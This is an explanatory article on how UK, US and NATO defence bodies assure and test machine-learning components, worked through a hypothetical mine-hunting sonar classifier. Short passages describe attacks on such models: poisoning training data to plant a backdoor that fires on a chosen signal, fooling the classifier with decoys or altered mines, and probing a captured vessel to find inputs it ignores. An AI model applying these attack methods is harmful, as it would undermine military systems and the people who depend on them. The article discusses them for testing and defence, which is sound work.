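# Assurance and certification of machine learning in military and defence procurement

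## What defence assurance is and why machine learning makes it harder

Assurance in defence procurement means gathering evidence about a military system and using it to argue that the system can be trusted for a stated use. Armed forces have long done this for ships, aircraft and weapons, and for the software inside them. They now also buy systems with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. These components detect objects in surveillance footage, suggest courses of action to planners and help plan supplies. Assurance methods developed for hand-written software suit them poorly, and the UK, the US and NATO are trying to adapt.

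A hypothetical navy wants to buy an uncrewed mine-hunting vessel. The vessel's sonar builds pictures of the seabed from echoes. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, flags mine-like objects in each picture for a human operator. The navy's central requirement is that the classifier must miss no more than 1 mine in 100 in stated sea conditions.

Before the vessel goes into service, the navy needs to know more than whether the classifier met that figure in a trial. It first needs to know that the vessel contains a learned component. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns of "hidden AI" that users or testers may not know about. The navy also needs to know in which waters the figure holds, how the classifier behaves elsewhere, and whether an enemy could raise the miss rate. Someone must then decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable.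 Delay can also put sailors at risk, since every month without the new vessel may be another month in which they enter minefields themselves.

### The basic terms

Most assurance evidence comes from test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), gives plain definitions of all four. A test checks a single function against a pass mark. An evaluation combines many tests with experimental use to reach an overall judgement. Verification compares the system with its specification, and validation compares it with what the user needs.

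An engineer who plays recordings of mines through the classifier and counts the misses is verifying the 1-in-100 requirement. A classifier that passes this test could still fail validation. If it flagged every object on the seabed, it would miss no mines, but it would leave the operator with as much work as before. Testers measure the two kinds of error separately, using two ratios defined in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems. Recall is the share of real mines that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of its flags that turn out to be mines. The navy's requirement amounts to a recall of at least 0.99. If a stretch of seabed holds 10 mines among 5,000 objects, flagging everything gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 10/5,000, or 0.002. The navy therefore needs a limit on false alarms as well, and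 it will probably notice this only when somebody considers the operator's workload.

Assurance includes all these activities and adds the argument. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) define it as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. Several of them work for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO). They call a system "assured" only when its stakeholders have enough confidence in that claim and have accepted the case for it. Dstl stresses that assurance is not a guarantee. The evidence may concern how a supplier built the system or how the finished product behaves, and it should include serious attempts to make the system fail. Dstl thinks a team that finds no bad news probably has not looked hard enough.

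Certification is narrower than assurance. An authorised body formally states that a system meets a specified standard, so a certificate is about as useful as that standard. Dstl wrote in 2021 that recognised good practice and consensus did not yet exist for AI, and that developers had to argue case by case.

Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. It also depends on exposure, since a fleet that hunts mines for ten years has many more chances to miss one than a single vessel on a short trial. Risk acceptance is the decision, by a named person with the authority to make it, that the residual risk (what remains once the safeguards are working) is tolerable. Test results inform that decision but do not settle it, because the same 1 per cent miss rate might be acceptable when clearing a route for uncrewed barges and far too high for a troopship.

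### How the chain works for conventional software

The mine-hunting vessel would also carry ordinary software. Suppose the navy requires that the vessel not sail on uncontrolled if the operator loses contact with it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, briefly describes how engineers traditionally handle such a requirement. They first turn it into a high-level software requirement, which sets out what the software must do. In this example, it must stop the engine when no message has arrived for ten seconds. They then write a low-level requirement for how the software will do this, using a timer that restarts with every message and a routine that sends the stop command when the timer reaches ten seconds. A programmer writes the few lines of code needed, and testers cut the link for nine seconds and then for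 eleven to check that the engine stops only in the second case.

Engineers keep records linking each step to the next, so a reviewer can trace a requirement down to the code and its test, or trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. If the engine fails to stop, an engineer can look for the faulty line and change it. The written rule also lets a test support conclusions about cases that nobody tried. A tester who has seen the engine stop after eleven seconds has good reason to expect the same after forty, because she can read the rule and see that it applies equally to both cases.

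The system also needs a safety argument, in which safety engineers list the hazards, show how the design controls each one and point to the evidence. Stopping can itself be a hazard, for example when a vessel stops in a shipping lane. In the UK, the engineers follow two defence standards, Def Stan 00-056 for the safety of whole systems and Def Stan 00-055 for software. The person responsible for the risk reads the argument and decides whether to sign it.

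This chain never produced certainty. Ordinary software also becomes unreliable outside the conditions its designers planned for, and even careful engineers leave errors in it. But a sceptic can usually find where the argument is weak.

### What a learned component changes

The sonar classifier contains code, but much of that code could be the same if the developer had trained it to tell cats from dogs. Its ability to detect mines comes from a large set of numbers, which the training process adjusted until the outputs matched a collection of labelled sonar pictures. The high-level requirement to "miss no more than 1 mine in 100" is clear, but nobody can write the low-level requirements beneath it or point to the line of code that meets it. The Ministry of Defence says that in machine learning, the trail between requirements and software often disappears at this low-level stage.

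Data mostly fills the gap. Dstl observes that training pictures with labels such as "mine" and "rock" express part of the requirement, though imprecisely. The loss function, the formula that scores mistakes during training, also expresses part of it. If the loss function penalises a missed mine and a false alarm equally, the classifier will learn a trade-off that the navy does not want. Under JSP 936, the developer must therefore show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. Their link to that requirement is much looser than the link between the ten-second rule and its timer.

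Machine learning also makes faults harder to repair. When the classifier misses a mine in a test, there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can add pictures and retrain, but the new version may fail at something the old one could do, so testers must check old behaviour as well as new. Two training runs on identical data can even produce different models, and the Department of Defense tells its testers to allow for this.

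Dependence on data also causes errors unrelated to programming. Suppose that most of the mines in the training pictures lay on sand and most of the rocks on gravel. The classifier might learn to recognise sand rather than mines. It would then score well on test pictures from the same survey and badly on pictures from another coast. The remedy is more varied data, but Kapusta and colleagues point out that testing may need more data than anyone can feasibly collect. A navy can record as many rocks as it likes, but it can't do the same with live enemy mines.

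Performance can then change even if nobody alters the software. Silt covers objects, and layers of warm and cold water bend sound. A learned component may depend heavily on such conditions in ways its developers did not foresee, and a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. Passing one test therefore tells us much less about similar cases than it did for the engine timer. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. The onboard computer can also affect performance, because it may save memory by storing the classifier's numbers less precisely than the machines that trained it. Dstl therefore recommends running most or all of the tests on the hardware that will go to sea.

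Defence systems also have to work against an opponent. A miss rate of 1 in 100 applies to mines like those in the tests, and an enemy who discovers which mines the classifier misses will lay those. The enemy might also change a mine's shape or coating, or scatter decoys until the operator stops believing the flags. An attacker who can alter a small part of the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the output only when a chosen signal is present, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include that signal. Attackers of conventional software generally need to find a flaw in the code or a way into the network, whereas fooling the sonar classifier may require no access to the vessel. Kapusta and colleagues worry that such attacks go untested because the cyber testers examine the usual software weaknesses, the safety board examines the machinery, and nobody tries a manipulated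 sensor reading.

People often cannot explain a particular output, and there is some disagreement about how much this matters. The Ministry of Defence holds that performance is what counts, because staff can measure a system's overall risk even when they cannot explain an individual decision. Kapusta and colleagues give explanation more weight, because operators may distrust advice they cannot follow and engineers struggle to diagnose a failure they do not understand. For the sonar vessel's operator, the ministry has the stronger position. An explanation may help her dismiss a rock that the classifier flagged, but it does not help with a mine that the classifier missed, because she never gets an alert to question. Explanation is much more useful to the engineers who have to reduce those misses.

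Learned components can still be acceptable despite these difficulties. The ministry accepts that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall result is still safe, and that a developer may argue that the AI carries no more risk than the people or equipment it replaces. Designers can also surround the component with ordinary software that detects problems and takes over. Under the directive, "AI must not be adopted" where the uncertainty is still too great.

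### Who holds which powers

The UK Ministry of Defence writes its rules on AI, and its organisations apply them. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit sets policy on AI ethics, and the Defence AI Centre (DAIC) gives technical guidance. Each defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who oversees its governance of AI and submits a yearly statement backed by evidence. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with a RAISO, including the Royal Navy and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. RAISOs do not develop, test or certify systems. Project leaders manage most risks locally, and the most serious ethical risks go to the ministry's second permanent under secretary, a very senior civil servant, or exceptionally to ministers. In October 2025 the ministry described these arrangements as being at a "formative stage".

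In the US, the Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since 2025, divides the powers among more offices. The under secretary for research and engineering approves plans for developmental testing, which is meant to find faults during development, in one class of major programmes. On other programmes that the office oversees, the under secretary advises the decision-maker. The CDAO issues guidance and helps to build common test tools. The armed services run the tests, and each programme manager must obtain the required certifications. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees trials with ordinary military users in realistic conditions, and decides whether programmes on its oversight list may depart from the testing rules for AI. Congress created this independent office in 1983 after a series of weapons failures, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E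 Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO. The office's reach has shrunk since the Secretary of Defense ordered staff cuts in May 2025. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. A faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, lies outside the office's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI is also short of staff, and had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

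NATO has less direct power, because its members buy and field most of the alliance's equipment and answer for it themselves. It influences them through common principles and through standards that could let one ally rely on another's evidence. In November 2024 its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, with support from the UK Ministry of Defence. Under British rules, an ally's approval does not replace a British check. If the Royal Navy wanted to use a sonar classifier that another member had developed, its RAISO would have to be satisfied that the classifier met UK policy.

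## Setting operating limits, requirements and data

Before anyone tests the sonar classifier, JSP 936 requires the project team to work out and write down what could go wrong, where the classifier will operate, how well it must perform there and what data it will learn from. Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch later, because testers can only check a system against the written requirements.

In the Ministry of Defence's directive, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" marks recommended good practice, which staff are expected to apply as far as possible. Much of the technical detail, including the desired properties of training data, comes under "should". A project can go ahead without meeting every "must", because the ministry accepts that some AI systems cannot meet every requirement and lets a project tailor the rules if the team assesses and manages the extra risk. In a cover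 note, the ministry calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

### Hazards and the operating domain

The team should first ask whether it needs AI. For systems with major or higher risk, the ministry wants a recorded and agreed argument for choosing AI over existing technology. It considers AI most useful in settings too varied for hand-written software to handle, and a cluttered seabed is a fair example.

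The team must then carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways in which the AI could introduce harm. This covers security as well as safety, and it should include failures in the data. Hazards for the classifier include missing a mine and, less obviously, being trained on pictures in which a tired analyst labelled mines as rocks. The team must pass new hazards up to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole vessel, who deal with them through derived requirements, which arise from the design rather than from the customer. For example, if the classifier often misses cylindrical mines that it sees end-on, the derived requirement might be that the vessel cover each strip twice, at right angles, which needs no retraining.

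The operating domain, which official texts call the "operational design domain", is the set of stated conditions in which a system has been shown to perform acceptably. The team must define it clearly and explain it to operators and to the people who own the risk. The ministry does not expect AI to be reliable outside its domain or free of errors inside it, so the team must also restrict where or when the system operates, or what it can do. For example, the navy might keep the vessel to charted areas, bar it from an area after a storm until the seabed has been surveyed again, and let the classifier flag objects but never declare a route clear.

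Testing may narrow the intended operating domain, because the approved domain includes only the environment in which the AI has demonstrated acceptable performance. If the navy asks for a classifier that works on sand, gravel and mud, and it passes only on sand and gravel, the approved domain excludes mud, and the navy has to decide whether it still wants the vessel.

For a civilian product, the project team must also identify what the ministry calls the "military delta", the difference between the civilian domain and the military one, and test how far performance drops across it. For example, a survey company might already use a similar vessel to find old bombs before builders put up a wind farm, but that work doesn't involve decoys, which an enemy might lay.

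### Performance targets and the lost trail

The team must define performance targets for the operating domain and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that suits the risk of failure, although the ministry's chapter on development says only that teams "should" state performance requirements alongside functional ones. Where AI replaces an existing method, the team must consider whether the old targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may try to show that the new system is "globally at least equivalent", meaning no worse overall than the old one. If operators on crewed minehunters miss 3 mines in 100, a classifier that misses 1 passes easily, but an overall comparison would not reveal whether it is worse than the crews on gravel.

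The ministry admits that without a trail from requirements to code, it is difficult to ensure that the software has met the requirements passed down to it. Some of the classifier's requirements can still be traced to code. For example, a rule that every flag must reach the operator's screen within two seconds is implemented in ordinary code, and the team should document it as usual. The team needs the substitute, an argument based on both the training algorithm and the data requirements, only for behaviour that the classifier learns.

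A small calculation shows why the algorithm and the data have to be considered together. Suppose the classifier estimates the probability *p* that an object is a mine, and the developer assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm and *w* to a missed mine. Ignoring an object then has an expected loss of *wp*, and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the classifier should flag the object whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *w*). If the two errors are weighted equally, it flags an object only if it is more likely than not to be a mine. With *w* at 99, it flags anything above a 1 per cent chance, which is much closer to what the navy meant.

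This works only if *p* is right, and that depends on the data. If half the objects in the training pictures were mines, the classifier will give an object that looks equally like a mine and a rock an even chance of being a mine. On a seabed with 10 mines among 5,000 objects, the true chance is about 1 in 500. A reviewer who saw only the algorithm, or only the data, would not notice the problem.

The ministry also asks for evidence about the design. Developers should justify the settings they chose before training and trace them to requirements. They should show that they have avoided overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. They must justify any outside software libraries they use and check the output.

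This is still a weaker argument than a written rule would allow. An engineer who wonders whether the classifier will find a mine covered in weed can only look for weedy mines in the data, and if there are none, in effect nobody wrote that requirement. The ministry does not specify how much evidence is enough. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in June 2026 and found eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument. They concluded that the directive is a foundation that needs further methods, guidance and organisational capability, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a news aggregator summary.

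### What the data must be like

Because the data carry so much of the requirement, the Ministry of Defence sets out four properties that they should have:

- **Relevant:** they suit the intended behaviour in the operating domain. Pictures from a deep-water survey may teach the classifier little about a harbour mouth.
- **Complete:** they come from across the range of possible inputs and take account of how often things occur in the real world.
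- **Balanced:** they contain enough of each class for the model to learn it, which may mean including more mines than a real seabed would hold.
- **Accurate:** they reflect the real application closely enough. The sensors should have the same characteristics as those on the vessel, and the labels should mark the right objects.

Completeness and balance can conflict. Extra examples of mines help in training but distort the results if they are also added to the final test data. Suppose a classifier finds 99 per cent of mines and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless objects. On a test set of 500 mines and 500 rocks, it raises 495 correct flags and 10 false ones, so 98 per cent of its flags are mines. On a seabed with 10 mines among 5,000 objects, the same classifier raises about 10 correct flags and 100 false ones, so only 9 per cent of its flags are mines and the operator has far more false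 alarms to rule out for each mine found.

The team must produce separate sets of data for training, test and verification. Developers train the model on the first set and use the test data to judge when it has learned enough. A separate team then checks the result on the verification data. This final check needs its own data because developers look at their test results repeatedly, and if they try fifty versions and keep the best, its score is partly luck. Machine-learning researchers usually call the developers' checking data a "validation set" and keep "test set" for the final check, so a supplier and a ministry official can easily misunderstand each other.

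The ministry says a team that splits one collection into three should check that each part has the same characteristics as the original. But a flaw in the original, such as mines that lay mostly on sand, will then appear in all three parts, and the verification data will not expose it. The ministry therefore recommends, but does not require, collecting verification data separately "where possible". This is probably the most valuable recommendation in the chapter for the sonar classifier.

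The rules on provenance, or where data came from, are stricter. The team must record provenance from collection until the data enter the model, and document that the data meet legal and ethical requirements. This applies to the ministry's own recordings as well as those from suppliers, partly to keep out weaknesses that an enemy has planted. The team must also control versions of the data as carefully as versions of the model. A model trained on classified data must be classified at least as highly, so a classifier trained on secret recordings of enemy mines must be at least secret.

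Few navies have enough of those recordings, and developers will want to fill the gap with synthetic data, such as computer-generated sonar images. The ministry asks them to validate carefully that such data suits the AI, since a model may rely on features that a person ignores. For example, a simulated mine might cast a slightly cleaner acoustic shadow than a real one. The image would convince an analyst, but the classifier would learn to identify mines by their clean shadows. The developer can check for this by testing the classifier on real mines that were not in the training data.

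### At the edge of the domain and beyond

Verification and validation must cover the whole operating domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. If the limit is 50 metres of water, the team needs results at 49 and 50 metres as well as at 30. The verification data should also include cases beyond the limit. The team should support any claim that the testing was sufficient with measures of coverage. For example, a domain with two seabed types, four depth bands and three wave heights has 24 combinations, and a coverage figure shows how many the team tested.

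Outside the domain, the classifier does not have to find mines, but the team must demonstrate that it behaves safely. Elsewhere, the directive limits this duty to inputs and excursions that a team can reasonably expect, which is a workable standard. Without that limit, the duty would be impossible to meet, since the ministry itself thinks it unlikely that anyone could identify every input outside the intended design. For many defence systems, the expected causes of such inputs and excursions include enemy action.

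The team then has to choose how the vessel should respond. The ministry mentions two options, "fail safe" and "fail operational". A vessel that fails safe might stop and mark the strip as unsearched, while one that fails operational might carry on and send every picture to the operator. The worst outcome would be for the vessel to cross a patch of mud, the classifier to find nothing and the operator to believe that the strip was clear.

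All of this depends on knowing when the vessel has left its operating domain. Instruments can measure depth and speed, but the type of seabed is harder to judge. The navy can limit the domain to known mine types, but that limit will not protect a ship, because no instrument can show those at sea that an enemy has laid a mine of a type missing from the training data.

### How much guidance is available

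The UK Ministry of Defence had issued the directive internally by May 2024, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), and published version 1.1 of Part 1 that November. It promised a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026. No later public version of Part 1 appears to exist. AGORA, a policy tracker, still listed version 1.1 in April 2026, in its entry *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*.

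Part 2 is meant to explain how to comply, but little of it is public. Its toolkit for assessing ethical risk is not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page on a training website made in collaboration with Dstl. *The UK's AI Principles*, on the same website, outlines the contents. Teams start with five questions: what they want to achieve, why they are using AI, whom it might affect, where they will use it and how it might fail. The answer to the fourth question, which covers the physical environment, type of mission and time pressure, could serve as a first sketch of an operating domain. The outline does not cover the harder technical problem of showing that an algorithm and its data meet the intent of a requirement. In October 2025 the Ministry of Defence described turning its policy into usable guidance for specific cases as an "ongoing task".

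The DAIC's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, published early in 2026, fills part of the gap. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, an article from the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook follows the life of an AI system and provides templates, checklists and a map of the assurance process that shows the evidence needed and the routes for escalating problems. Its main tools are short documents called cards. A model card records a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. Data cards and system cards add what a model card leaves out, and the system card is meant to be the single reference for system-level risks and the system's environment. The section on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote the article. The cards give the navy a standard place to record the classifier's operating domain, but completing a card does not ensure that the domain is well defined.

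### A worked example

Suppose the navy's first draft reads: "The classifier shall detect mines in UK coastal waters in normal conditions with 99 per cent accuracy, using representative data." The table compares this with a more careful version, using invented figures.

| Subject | Vague version | Careful version |
|---|---|---|
| Place | UK coastal waters | Charted areas 10 to 50 metres deep, on sand or gravel |
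| Weather | Normal conditions | Waves up to 1.25 metres |
| Targets | Mines | Listed types of mine lying on the seabed, at least 60 centimetres across and less than a quarter buried |
| Equipment | Not stated | The named sonar at 4 to 8 knots, with the classifier running on the vessel's own computer |
| Performance | 99 per cent accuracy | No more than 1 mine in 100 missed, on sand and on gravel separately; no more than 2 in 100 harmless objects flagged |
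| Outside the limits | Not stated | Mark the strip as unsearched and alert the operator |
| Training and test data | Representative data | Recordings from five coasts, with every listed mine type on both seabeds, and a record of who collected and labelled each one |
| Verification data | Not stated | Real recordings by a separate team from two other coasts, including some on mud and in deeper water |

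A classifier that never flags anything could meet a vaguely worded accuracy requirement. On a seabed with 10 mines among 5,000 objects, it would miss every mine but still be 99.8 per cent accurate, because it would be right about the other 4,990 objects.

Changing "accuracy" to "share of mines found" would stop that, but a supplier could still test mostly where mines are easy to find. Suppose a trial uses 950 mines on sand and 50 on gravel, and the classifier misses 10, all on gravel. It has found 99 per cent of the mines overall but only 80 per cent of those on gravel. The careful version prevents this by setting a limit for each type of seabed, although the navy then needs enough mines on each type to measure the result. The vague version would also let the supplier collect all its data in a single bay and call them representative. If a ship later struck a mine in a heavy swell, the navy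 and the supplier could argue for years about whether the conditions had been normal.

When the operating domain is defined precisely, a supplier whose classifier performs poorly on gravel may be tempted to propose a domain of sand only, which would make every figure in the table look excellent. The team can catch this by comparing the proposed domain with the waters that the navy has to clear. If the main channel into a naval base runs over gravel, a classifier approved only for sand is no use there, even though it meets its specification.

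## From laboratory tests to operational trials

Once the navy has a careful specification, it can begin testing. A US programme would divide the work into developmental testing and operational testing, which involves ordinary sailors. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the Air Force's developmental testers have traditionally concentrated on safe flight and on whether the aircraft meets its contract, and its operational testers on tactics and operating concepts.

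A learned component adds to this work. Testers can try the classifier on recordings before the vessel is built, but they also have to find out what the operator does with its flags. The table sets out the stages as they might apply to the mine-hunting vessel. The stages overlap in practice because testers reuse evidence from one stage in the next.

| Stage | Who runs it | What goes in | What they measure | Report | Decision |
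|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The developer, then government testers | Sonar recordings, some of which the developer has never seen | Recall, precision and resistance to odd or hostile inputs | Test results and a model card | Whether to retrain the classifier or install it |
| Whole system | Government developmental testers, with the contractor | The classifier on the vessel's own computer, with its sonar and controls | Whether the parts work together and what an error leads to | Developmental test report | Whether the vessel is ready for operational testing |
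| Operators | Developmental and operational testers | Sailors, their screens and realistic tasks | Reliance, workload and errors caught | Part of the other test reports | Whether to change the screen, the training or the operator's role |
| Operational testing | The service's operational test agency | Ordinary crews on realistic missions | Effectiveness and suitability | The agency's report, and one from DOT&E if it oversees the programme | Whether to buy and field the vessel |
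| Live-fire testing | Live-fire test organisations | Realistic attacks, including attacks on the data and the model | Survivability and, for weapons, lethality | Live-fire report | Whether the vessel needs more protection |

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, in effect since December 2024, sets rules for the last two stages and extends into the earlier ones. It covers every purchasing route, including secret programmes. Two guidebooks from 2025 cover developmental testing but are only advisory.

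### The model alone

The manual requires four sets of data, one more than the British directive. Developers use two of them to train and tune the model, and share a third with the testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, from the developers. It must contain nothing from the other three, and it should represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs and include conditions that the model has not met. For the sonar classifier, this would rule out a final test that used only pictures from the training survey, which the British directive does not prevent.

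Even this set loses some of its value if the testers tell the developer which mines the classifier missed, because the next version's score will partly reflect that information. The manual partly deals with this by having the set grow over time. It also allows the set to contain synthetic data, though test plans must clearly identify which data are real.

The manual names several techniques for choosing inputs, including combinatorial testing, which covers interactions between conditions. Suppose the vessel has to work on two types of seabed, in four depth bands and three wave heights, at four speeds and against four types of mine. That makes 384 combinations, but a well-chosen set of 16 includes every pair of conditions, such as deep water with gravel. Testing those 16 may still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide. The method also covers only which combinations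 to test, and the number of mines to use in each is a separate statistical problem.

Differential testing compares similar programs and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. It could save the navy a lot of labelling, because testers could run two classifiers on months of unlabelled recordings and ask analysts to examine only the objects on which they differ. This would not reveal a mine that both classifiers had missed. Fuzz testing feeds a program random and unexpected inputs, which for the classifier might include a sonar picture with half its lines missing.

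The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of a system. An engineer might prove that changing the brightness of a particular image by up to 1 per cent cannot change a classifier's label from "mine" to "rock". The proof covers countless untested images, but only those close to the original, and it does not show that the original label was correct.

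The February guidebook also recommends involving testers from the start of development. They can then object to a requirement that nobody could test, and early results can influence how the navy plans to use the vessel. For example, if early tests show that the classifier performs poorly on mines seen end-on, the navy can take this into account when it chooses the search pattern.

### The whole system

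The Department of Defense lists what tests of the model alone "may include" and what tests of the integrated system "must include". The stricter wording for the integrated system makes sense because sailors depend on the vessel, not on the classifier's laboratory score. When testing the integrated system, testers must examine how the model interacts with other components and with its operators, what its errors could lead to, and whether compressing it to fit the onboard computer has changed its behaviour.

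When a system contains several models, evaluators must also consider their combined effect. A minehunting vessel, for example, might use a classifier to find mines in sonar data and a second model to steer. If the steering model turns sharply to avoid a buoy, the sonar picture may smear and the classifier may miss a mine. Both models could still pass their own tests, because the steering tests would not count missed mines and the classifier's test recordings might all come from vessels travelling in straight lines.

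Once the vessel steers itself, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) also applies. It covers military systems that act physically and independently. Without an operator in continuous control, some responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester. A sailor at the wheel would probably stop for a swimmer even if no requirement mentioned swimmers, but testers of a self-steering vessel have to anticipate the swimmer.

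The guidebook recommends methods that let testers increase risk gradually. They can begin in simulation, then put the steering software on a cheaper substitute boat. Next they can combine live and simulated elements, for example by sending the real vessel through open water while feeding its computer the positions of imaginary ships, so that a wrong turn doesn't cause a collision. The guidebook also recommends runtime assurance, in which monitoring software can intervene when the system approaches an unsafe state, and cognitive instrumentation, which records what the software perceived and decided. Without these records, testers could not tell whether the vessel avoided a buoy because the software recognised it or because the vessel was already turning.

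### Why a good classifier can make a poor team

Military testing has concentrated on the technical product and neglected how it fits in with its operators, according to Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the classifier flags a share *r* of the mines, the operator confirms a share *a* of those flagged mines, and she finds for herself a share *c* of the mines that the classifier missed. Together they find:

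*ra* + (1 − *r*)*c*

The classifier meets the navy's requirement, so *r* is 0.99. On the seabed described earlier, only about 9 per cent of the objects it flags are mines. After hours of dismissing rocks, the operator also dismisses 1 in 10 of the flagged mines, so *a* is 0.9. She no longer looks at unflagged objects, so *c* is 0. Together, the operator and classifier find 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89 per cent, of the mines and miss about 11 in 100. The classifier alone misses 1 in 100, and the crews of the old minehunters missed 3.

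Asking the operator to search the unflagged pictures would barely help, because the classifier misses only 1 mine in 100. Even if she found all of those, she could wrongly dismiss only about 1 flagged mine in 100 before the team fell short of the navy's target. Reducing false alarms would probably help more. If a weaker classifier flagged only 80 per cent of mines, her search would be far more valuable. A trial with an early version of the classifier can therefore lead the navy to train its operators for the wrong task.

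The February guidebook includes "calibrated trust" among the things to test, meaning trust that matches the system's actual reliability, which varies with conditions. An operator who has learned to trust the classifier over sand may keep trusting it over mud, even if it is less reliable there.

### Measuring reliance, workload and error-catching

The most direct test compares people working alone, the AI working alone and the two together. In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked companies for a system that could make this comparison, as Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*. The unit wanted the system to measure workload, usability and mission performance in each case, simulate stress and failing networks, and work with any contractor's AI without favouring one vendor. The request suggests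 that the Pentagon did not yet have a common tool for such tests.

For the sonar vessel, each crew could examine one batch of recordings without the classifier and a comparable batch with it. Half the crews should start with the classifier and half without, so that practice and fatigue don't favour either condition. The comparison would show whether the classifier helped, but to find out why, testers also need to record what each operator did after every output.

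Testers should report how often operators accept correct and incorrect outputs separately, because the overall rate of agreement with the classifier can mislead. Suppose 98 per cent of the classifier's outputs are correct. One operator accepts 98 per cent of the correct outputs and 90 per cent of the incorrect ones, while another accepts 95 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. The first agrees with the classifier about 98 per cent of the time and the second about 94 per cent, but the second catches eight times as many errors.

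Because a good classifier makes few errors, testers may have to plant some. If testers plant too many, the operators will become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at sea. A better trial might scatter a few errors through long, dull shifts, but it would have to run far longer to include enough errors.

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 addresses some of this by requiring operational testers to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what a system does, including when it leaves the conditions in which it performs as expected, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers could send the mine-hunting vessel across a patch of mud without warning the operator, and time how long the operator takes to notice that the flags have stopped.

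The manual oddly defines workload as how much work the system can handle. A system could do well on that measure by producing flags faster than anyone could check them. But elsewhere the manual calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators.

Testers often measure human workload by asking people. An article in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reproduces a ten-point scale for pilots. Pilots answer questions such as whether they could complete the task and whether the workload was tolerable, and a score of 10 means they abandoned the task. Surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), and the office wants testers to design them scientifically. A rating given at the end of a shift can still fail to reflect ten difficult minutes in the middle, so it makes sense to compare it with the operator's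 errors and response times.

Results from a crew's first encounter with a system may not remain valid either. If a new version of the classifier makes different mistakes, an experienced operator will still distrust it where the old version failed. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) calls for users to take part in testing throughout a system's life, and for traditional methods to change to suit AI that needs continuing evaluation. In the September guidebook, the DoD acknowledges that its models and measures for teams of humans and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature.

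### Operational and live-fire testing

The service's operational test agency takes the vessel to sea with an ordinary crew to test whether they can clear a channel with it (effectiveness) and whether they can keep it working and use it safely (suitability). Under the manual, the agency's evaluation also considers the DoD's five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability includes the ability to switch the system off if it behaves in unintended ways.

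The agency must define what would count as an adequate test. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the real operating environment. Neither measure is enough by itself. Recordings from an Arctic fjord would differ greatly from the training data but would be a poor test of a vessel meant for the Gulf. Test plans must also state when and how often developers retrain the models, including during the trial. If they retrain the classifier halfway through, the crew will have tested two classifiers, and the combined score may not accurately measure the performance of either.

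DOT&E reviews the test plans for programmes it oversees and sends its own reports to Congress and the Secretary of Defense. The aim is to identify the conditions in which a system performs well or fails, so that engineers can fix faults before the armed forces field it.

Live-fire testing traditionally involves firing weapons at a vehicle or ship to see what survives. For AI-enabled systems, the manual also requires testers to try to poison the data and deceive the model. They must test interrogation, which means querying the system to learn about it. For example, an enemy who had captured a vessel might show it hundreds of shapes to find one that it ignores. Testers must also test extraction, which means using AI techniques to retrieve particular information from data.

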